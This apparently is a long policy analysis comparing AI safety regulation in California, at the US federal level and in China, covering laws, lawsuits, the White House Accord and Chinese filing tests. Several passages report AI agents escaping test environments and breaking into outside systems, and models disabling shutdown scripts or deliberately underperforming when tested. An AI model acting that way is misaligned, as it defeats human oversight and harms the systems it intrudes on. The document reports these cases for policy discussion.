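SB 53 does not require developers to say what data they used to train a model. Another California law, AB 2013, has done so since 1 January 2026. As IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains, it requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians to disclose a high-level summary of the datasets behind them. The duty resembles the EU's training summary. (California's rules on labelling AI-generated content are in a separate law, SB 942.)

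xAI, which had also declined to sign the EU code's chapters on transparency and copyright, sued to block AB 2013 days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that the law destroys its trade secrets and violates several constitutional protections, including the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports.

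xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Attorney General Rob Bonta replied that the law requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) has the filing). American courts generally give states more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other speech. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief supported disclosure on the ground that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from a Washington policy group, expected a ruling later in 2026 and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

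The appeal also matters for SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that any law forcing a company to publish information about its products regulates speech, and that the outcome of a challenge can depend on how strictly a court reviews the law. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk may be harder to defend than a duty to describe datasets, because the assessment involves more opinion. A ruling for xAI could therefore invite challenges to the safety laws, although a court could limit its reasoning to trade secrets.

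### The record of compliance with SB 53

The first serious allegation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had classed this programming model as its first with a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

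OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

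If the case went to court, a judge would have to interpret OpenAI's safety framework much as judges interpret contracts. SB 53's good-faith exception protects only a company's statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. But if the judge found the framework ambiguous, OpenAI could argue that it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

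The second test came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

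Under California's SB 53, anyone can read a developer's safety framework or system card, but the summaries of internal risks are confidential. The law gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or demand its test results. California's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

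Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local's September 2026 account mentions no penalty under SB 53. Other states have turned to older laws. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, announces a letter in which a group of attorneys general argue that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have publicly called for a stronger SB 53.

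### The case for holding companies to their own plans

According to the preamble to California's SB 53, the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law makes the practice compulsory and lets companies decide how to build and test their models. *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers accountable.

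A company that finds a better test can therefore adopt it without waiting for the legislature to amend a statute. Legislators also do not have to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much, which developers know more about.

Enforcement, like the EU's duties, protects careful companies from rivals that cut corners. Because the safety frameworks are public, outsiders can help catch a company that doesn't follow its own. The Midas Project made its complaint without access to OpenAI's computers, by comparing the company's published framework with the safeguards reported for the new model.

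State politicians also say that the federal government has left AI regulation to them. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he told reporters that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied much of its wording, so a developer can use largely the same framework and system card in all three states. California and New York can also let developers follow an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents, and Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole Act if those rules include independent audits.

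### Companies set their own bar

Critics object that a company can comply with SB 53 by promising very little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low bar, requiring only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and change it when necessary. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. The Attorney General can check a promise to withhold any model above a certain test score, but not a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards".

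Companies can also weaken their safety commitments later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes its reasons within 30 days, so a company could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and announce the change afterwards.

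Defenders can point to the ten compulsory topics, which stop a company from omitting an awkward subject such as the internal use of its models. Because companies must justify changes, customers, journalists and employees can see when one weakens its commitments. New York's office could add requirements, and the Illinois auditors may expose promises that are too vague to check. Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign, and that the work was unfinished.

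These replies show that the three laws can make a weak plan embarrassing, but none sets a minimum level of safety. SB 1047 would have been stricter. According to Mission Local, it would have required companies to determine whether their products could lead to mass death, maintain a kill switch and undergo yearly outside audits. In September 2026, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. Such a pact would be voluntary, but California law would require any large developer that wrote the pact's terms into its published framework to keep them.

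### Fines are small beside revenue

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies it can apply to, those with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's ceiling would allow a fine on Alphabet more than 9,000 times as large. A company that stands to earn far more than $1 million from an early release could treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

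The limit applies to each violation, however, so a company that breaks several promises could owe several million dollars. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, and a court might treat the same misleading sentence in three system cards as one violation or three. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that misleads the public about safety may also face a consumer protection case.

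Supporters can also argue that the lawsuit would hurt a company more than the fine. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents, question executives under oath and ask a court to find that the company had misled the public about the risk of mass deaths, and business customers and investors would notice. The threat is more serious for a company that sells itself as careful than for one whose customers care mainly about price and performance. It also depends on an attorney general who is willing to sue and has staff who can understand the evidence.

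## The US federal government: voluntary commitments and the dispute over state law

Congress has never passed a law that sets general duties for AI developers. Federal policy on the most capable models consists mainly of companies' promises to the White House, agreements under which government scientists test new models, and presidential orders to federal agencies. President Donald Trump's administration prefers this arrangement and has tried to stop the states from writing their own binding rules.

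In July 2023, President Joe Biden's White House announced the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in which developers agreed, among other things, to have their systems tested before release. The White House also planned an executive order and bipartisan legislation, but only the order followed. Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI that October. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests.

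Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the closest thing the country had to a federal reporting duty for frontier developers. He did not need a vote in Congress, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order at any time.

### The fight over preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can use this power, known as preemption, to set a national minimum and let states demand more. It can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even if it sets no federal rule to replace theirs.

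Republicans in Congress first tried to ban state AI regulation for 10 years through a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of the president's priorities. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Given that margin, almost every Republican senator must have voted to remove it. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, tried again that September with a bill for a temporary moratorium, Common Dreams reported. Meanwhile, states considered about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150.

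The administration then turned to powers it could use without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also outlines limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", as CSIS explains.

The order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is invalid, for example because it conflicts with existing federal rules or unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Laws that force companies to publish information may be easier to challenge, because the government could use the free-speech argument that xAI is making against California's training data law.

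The threat to funding can work without a lawsuit, since legislators may drop a bill rather than risk losing money. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, but notes that it did not stop the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California had enacted SB 53 before the order appeared, so Illinois is better evidence of the order's limits. Its governor signed the strictest of the three laws almost seven months after the order.

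On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national policy framework. CSIS describes them as a lean document with seven pillars, one of which is "preempting cumbersome state AI laws", existing and future. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists other pillars, such as supporting creators, defending free speech and preparing workers for AI. The December order had asked for such a proposal and told the drafters not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. The order did not list laws on catastrophic risk among these exceptions.

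As of December 2026, Congress has not passed the March framework or any other law that preempts state AI rules, so the three state safety laws remain in force. The executive order still gives the administration a way to sue states or put pressure on their budgets. Developers have to comply with the state laws, but a court could strike them down or Congress could override them.

### What six companies promised in the Accord

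The most important federal document on severe risks is now the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the title does not refer to a more advanced kind of system. Some accounts call the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Microsoft and Amazon signed that code but are not parties to the Accord.

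The companies agreed to four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, a company should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

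The passage about hacking followed several accidents that summer. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission, and notes that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents during testing. The Accord addresses such accidents more directly than the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 because it expressly covers training. Neither law clearly covers these accidents.

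But the Accord has no penalties for companies that break their commitments. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". A company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might face a case under consumer protection law, but one that admitted missing a deadline probably would not.

The promises initially had no deadlines. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force met with the six companies, and on 3 December the White House published the deadlines they had agreed on.

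By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

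The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. At the White House, Amodei was more guarded than Trump. He said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

### Proposals for a federal law

The most developed proposal for a federal law is the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees it as an attempt to apply the approach of California, New York and Illinois nationwide.

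Under the draft, frontier developers would have to disclose how they reduce risks and report safety incidents to the director of CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI would also license private organisations to audit large developers. Each model would undergo an outside assessment before reaching the market, whereas the Illinois law requires only a yearly audit of the company. In return, the Act would preempt other state law, giving developers a single set of rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the reporting duties would be enforced, but gives no figures for fines.

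The centre calls the draft more onerous than the EU's regime, in which a manufacturer may declare that its own product meets the requirements. That comparison applies to the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's code of practice already calls for independent evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models. For those models, the American draft would go further mainly by making outside assessment compulsory and letting a federal agency decide who is qualified to do it.

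Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, proposed their own bill in September 2026. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December.

Amodei asked for much stricter legislation in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the leading laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

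His company had asked for far less in 2025. Its proposal for legislators, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, focused on disclosure by the largest developers. CSIS compared nine laws and proposals and was surprised that only this one left out measures to protect model weights.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's new plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford resident evaluators and long risk assessments, while a new competitor may not be able to, so strict rules could protect the companies already in the lead. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would mostly delay companies that already have a much stronger model, possibly including Anthropic. A power to block training is more vulnerable to it, since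 officials might listen to established companies about which newcomers' projects were too risky. Exempting smaller developers, as the state laws do, could limit this danger, but a fast-growing rival would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

The federal measures and the House draft differ in legal force as much as in content.

| Measure | Legal force | Duties for developers | Oversight | Effect on state law |
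|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies | None | Justice Department and funding agencies | Lawsuits and possible loss of funds |
| March 2026 framework | Recommendation to Congress | None until Congress acts | Left to legislation | Would preempt "cumbersome" laws |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, without penalties | Internal controls, safety team, outside auditor, board committee | Company boards; White House task force follows progress | None |
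| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Disclosure, incident reports, outside assessment | CAISI | Would preempt it |

### The administration's case: speed, China and one national rule

Administration officials argue that the greater danger is delaying a technology that can make the country richer and stronger. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told a summit in New Delhi that Vance had sought a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The published text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), describes the future as "something to be built, not awaited". Trump made a similar economic argument at the signing of the Accord, predicting "unbelievable growth". According to Rugaber and colleagues, investment in data centres had already sped up the economy.

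Kratsios still favours some regulation, sector by sector, MeriTalk reported. On this view, a health regulator should deal with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking, because each knows the harms in its own field. A single AI regulator would have to learn all of these fields and might slow down harmless uses along with dangerous ones. But some severe risks do not belong to any one sector. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may not be a medical product, and an agent could escape from a laboratory before any customer uses it.

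Voluntary agreements can also take effect faster than laws. Illinois legislators passed an audit law in 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028, while the six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. The companies can also change their methods without waiting for a new statute. Londono (2026) gives the Accord qualified support in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

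Competition with China makes officials even less willing to accept delay. CSIS describes winning the global AI race, particularly against China, as the aim of the administration's whole policy. If American companies had to wait for approval while Chinese rivals released new models, the United States could lose customers, talent and military advantages, and its rivals would then shape how the world uses AI. Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

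The argument that regulation would hold the US back in its AI race with China is strongest against rules that delay a release, but existing state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. China also has its own rules, including checks that many services must pass before they open to the public. The administration has itself been willing to restrict developers when it sees a threat to national security, as it did in June 2026 when it issued an export directive on two Anthropic models.

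Officials add that a model sold nationwide should have one set of rules. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so it may follow the strictest state's law everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to do this, much as global companies did with the EU's data protection rules. Legislators elected only by Illinois voters would then decide how a Californian company serves customers in Texas.

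This is the best argument for preemption, but it is stronger for some laws than for others. The roughly 1,200 bills of 2025 covered many subjects, and having to follow many conflicting laws would be a significant burden for a company. The three state safety laws are similar enough to add little to that burden.

### The case against: unenforceable promises and a possible gap

Critics of the Accord mainly object that a promise is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company's business. A company may sincerely intend to fix every problem its auditor finds, then learn that a fix would delay a release while a competitor moves ahead. The Accord gives no regulator the power to make it wait. Four of the six signatories were already on the Future of Life Institute's list of companies that had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

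The government has influence over the signatories outside the text of the Accord. In May 2026 the Department of War reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, and it could threaten to switch suppliers. That threat may not be very credible if officials regard the products as essential to national security. Companies may also want to please the administration for reasons unrelated to safety.

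Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether self-policing works, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Illinois, by contrast, requires companies to publish at least a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Secrecy is also a problem elsewhere in federal policy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September 2026 to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports his order of 2 June, and argued that officials should develop it transparently.

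State law can partly make up for these weaknesses. A large developer that wrote its Accord commitments into its SB 53 framework would have to keep them under California law. If Congress preempted SB 53, the federal commitments would remain but lose this means of enforcement.

The effects of preemption would therefore depend heavily on what Congress put in place of state law. The moratorium the Senate rejected would have set aside state rules for ten years without requiring developers to do anything. The Great American AI Act would replace them with national duties, some stricter than the state rules. A supporter of strong safety rules could reasonably oppose the moratorium and accept the Act. Even a strong federal law could leave a gap if it cancelled state duties at once but gave CAISI a year or two to license auditors. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the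 federal duties began.

A national ceiling would also end the states' experiments. CSIS regards the states as test beds for federal policy, and the history of outside audits supports this view. Legislators dropped mandatory third-party audits from the final versions of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois adopted them, and the House draft would extend them to the whole country. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, Illinois could not have enforced its audit law, and federal legislators would get no state audit results to learn from.

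## China: security assessment and filing before a service opens to the public

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it, give the results to the government and wait for a place on an official list. No American law requires this, and the EU's AI Act does not require it for general-purpose models. China has no general AI law, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), its lead regulator of AI services, runs the procedure under a series of narrow rules. China's guidance on severe risks, such as loss of control, does not bind companies.

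### From video feeds to chatbots

The procedure first applied to apps that choose which news and videos people see. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, starts with the provisions on recommendation algorithms, which came into force in 2022. Officials feared that such algorithms could steer public opinion without anyone being accountable. The provisions therefore require a filing and a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly those that can spread views or help people organise. They also give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations.

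In 2023 the CAC added rules on "deep synthesis", which covers software that generates or substantially alters text, images, sound or video. The main concern was deepfakes and cloned voices. The rules require companies to verify users' real names, manage training data and mark synthetic content. They divide duties among the company that runs a service, the firm that supplies its technology and the user.

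The generative AI measures came later in 2023 and apply to chatbots that serve the public in China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, prevent unlawful or discriminatory output and handle complaints. If a service falls under the 2022 filing rules, its provider must complete the filing and any required security assessment before launch. The measures exempt research and development that the public cannot access, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing.

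China's legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law, effective from 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, notes that the article creates no new obligations for developers. According to Legal 500, the article is valuable because it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

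| Rules | In force since | Subject | Main duties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions | 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Filing, security assessment, opt-out for users |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 2023 | Generated or altered media | Real-name checks, marks on synthetic content |
| Generative AI measures | 2023 | Generative services for the public | Lawful training data, content controls, filing |
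| Labelling measures | September 2025 | AI-generated content | Visible labels and hidden identifiers |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | 2026 | State policy on AI | None |
| Ethics review measures (trial) | March 2026 | AI research and technology | Internal ethics committee, outside experts for some high-risk work |
| Measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Companion chatbots | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI, safeguards against dependency |

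### One chatbot on its way to the public

A company that has trained a language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot in a phone app has to file, because anyone can download the app and ask it about politics or the news. A factory that uses the same model only to write its own maintenance reports does not have to file. A company that builds its app on another firm's filed model normally needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office of the CAC.

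The company tests its own chatbot. TC260, the national standards committee, set out the tests in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over from that document in November 2025. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, so it isn't legally enforceable in itself. But regulators widely use such standards to judge whether a company complies with the law, as Legal 500 explains.

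The standard divides the risks into 31 types in five groups. Eight types concern violations of "core socialist values", including inciting subversion of the state, but also terrorism, violence and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 types, and two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each to find out whether the model refuses the right requests. The 2024 text sets these minimum results:

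| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

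With the minimum samples, a chatbot passes the two refusal tests if it answers no more than 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and refuses no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. A company that made its chatbot refuse every question mentioning China's political system or history would risk failing the second test, because the bank of permitted questions includes those subjects. The main test is more lenient, since it allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

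The company then submits an application form to the provincial office of the CAC. It attaches its assessment report, the user agreement, the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials at the provincial office check the documents and ask the chatbot their own questions through test accounts. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national CAC for further review.

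Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list with the company's name, location and filing number. The company must show the model's name and filing number in its app. Users can check that a chatbot has a filing, but they can't see its test results, the keyword list or any changes officials requested. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and it has added more since.

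The CAC also looks for companies that skip the procedure or neglect their duties after launch. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI services, whose targets included missing filings, poor control of training data and weak capacity to review content for safety. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations.

### A framework revised every September

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework contains the guidance on severe risks and covers far more than the filing tests do. The committee has published a new version during each national cybersecurity week since 2024. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise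 companies.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, sorted risks into those inherent in AI and those that come from its use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that this version already covered the possibility of AI helping malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) reports that it also raised the possibility that AI would become autonomous and try to seize control from humans. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration because it set out goals and principles more than methods.

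Version 2.0, released a year later, gave more practical guidance. It contained more than 30 measures for different stages of an AI system's life, such as being able to return to an earlier version of a model. It kept the concern about weapons and introduced a way to grade risks by severity. It also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new focus on human control a "major leap", China Daily reported.

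TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026 and devotes much more space to agents. Its preface explains that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which gives errors in software more ways to cause harm in the physical world. The section on agents describes four sources of trouble:

- An agent may have too many permissions, or someone may steal its credentials.
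- It may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may change its goal.
- The tools it calls may be compromised.
- False information may enter its memory and distort later decisions.

An appendix sets out how to manage these risks.

Version 3.0 is also more concrete about loss of control. Version 1.0 described AI seizing control as a future possibility, but TC260 now cites cases that the industry has reported. Some models disabled a shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In some cases, a model seeking a better test score broke out of its isolated environment and entered real external systems. TC260 names no companies, but the last description closely resembles the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Unlike the EU's AI Act and SB 53, the Chinese framework expressly covers such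 accidents, though only as guidance.

In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of this progress could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. It does not set a limit on research into self-improving AI. For catastrophic risks, it calls for work towards guidelines that people can agree on, but these do not exist yet.

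TC260 also treats export controls as a risk to the safety of AI. Under supply chain safety, its document lists the danger that certain countries will use them to cut off chips, software and services. American officials say such controls protect national security.

### What binds the makers of agents

The Chinese documents of 2026 that lawyers have described as new rules on agents do not all have the same force. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao lists agents, ethics and human-like chatbots as three subjects of new regulatory developments in July 2026. Legal 500 also mentions rules on agents in its introduction, but its list of subjects covered by administrative measures from the CAC and other authorities includes ethics and human-like AI, not agents. The safest reading is that the July document on agents gives direction to companies and officials without creating separate enforceable duties.

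The committee's technical work on agents does not bind companies either. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats and matches them with safeguards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

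Agents still fall under binding rules that regulators wrote for other purposes. A company that offers the public an agent built on a language model must follow the generative AI measures. The ethics review measures may also require outside experts to review highly autonomous AI in settings where a failure could endanger people. This review is the closest thing to a binding check on loss of control, but whether it applies depends on where a company uses the system. An agent that writes software inside a laboratory might not need one, even if it were more capable than an agent that helps run a power station.

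### The general law that has not arrived

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. Scholars have written their own drafts, which have no legal force. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, whose drafting was led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate duties for foundation models (large models on which other products depend) and require licences for high-risk activities. A draft by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law would strengthen oversight of advanced systems and set fuller rules on who is liable for harm. AI Safety in China was still covering experts' draft laws in October 2026.

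The lead drafters of the two proposals also wrote an article in *Science* with experts from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argued for simplifying and harmonising the existing rules, possibly through a single law. They praised China's exemptions for scientific research and open-source models as good for innovation, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the risk of extreme misuse.

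For now, technical standards supply much of the detail that a general law might have contained. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of them are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The other 29 cover general subjects, one of which is security and trustworthiness. The agency also announced a guideline on the risks of generative AI, developed with several other countries, that addresses common problems such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. The agency did not mention weapons or loss of control in the announcement.

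### Why Chinese officials prefer small steps

Legal 500 describes China's method as a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a rule for one technology or use once its dangers become visible. They can do this quickly because they build on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. For example, when companion chatbots raised fears that lonely or young users would become emotionally dependent, officials wrote measures for those services without changing the rules for other chatbots. A legislature writing one comprehensive law would have to agree on many unrelated subjects before any of it took effect.

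Testing before launch is the most distinctive part of China's approach. A popular chatbot can reach millions of people within days, and a correction will not reach everyone who received a harmful answer. The company also has a strong reason to launch early and trust that its filters work. A prior review makes it produce evidence that they do while officials can still block the launch. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, nobody in the state government has to read a developer's assessment before release.

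Officials also argue that rules must change as fast as the technology. In a television interview, Wen described the framework's yearly revisions with a Chinese phrase that roughly means "small steps, run fast" (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, 2026). Version 3.0 supports the argument, since it covered escapes from test environments within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. TC260 also wants regulators to use "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can try new products and correct mistakes at limited risk.

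The framework describes innovation in AI as the first priority and calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk of each use. Wen told China Central Television that "the emphasis on safety does not stifle innovation", and warned that innovation without safety could become destructive.

This approach has its own drawbacks. Writing rules for one technology at a time leaves gaps until officials notice the next problem, and Zhao finds that the earlier measures gave only limited guidance on ethics, agents and human-like chatbots. A company with several products may also have to follow half a dozen sets of rules, so even some experts who advise on Chinese AI policy want to consolidate them. Yearly revision works well for guidance but would be harder on companies if it applied to the binding tests.

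### Tests of what a chatbot says

Critics of the filing system argue that it protects the Communist Party more than the public. Sheehan and Singer found that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, which supports the critics' argument. The design of the tests also supports it, because the standard lists "core socialist values" first among its groups of risks, and the questions a model should refuse come only from that group and the one on discrimination.

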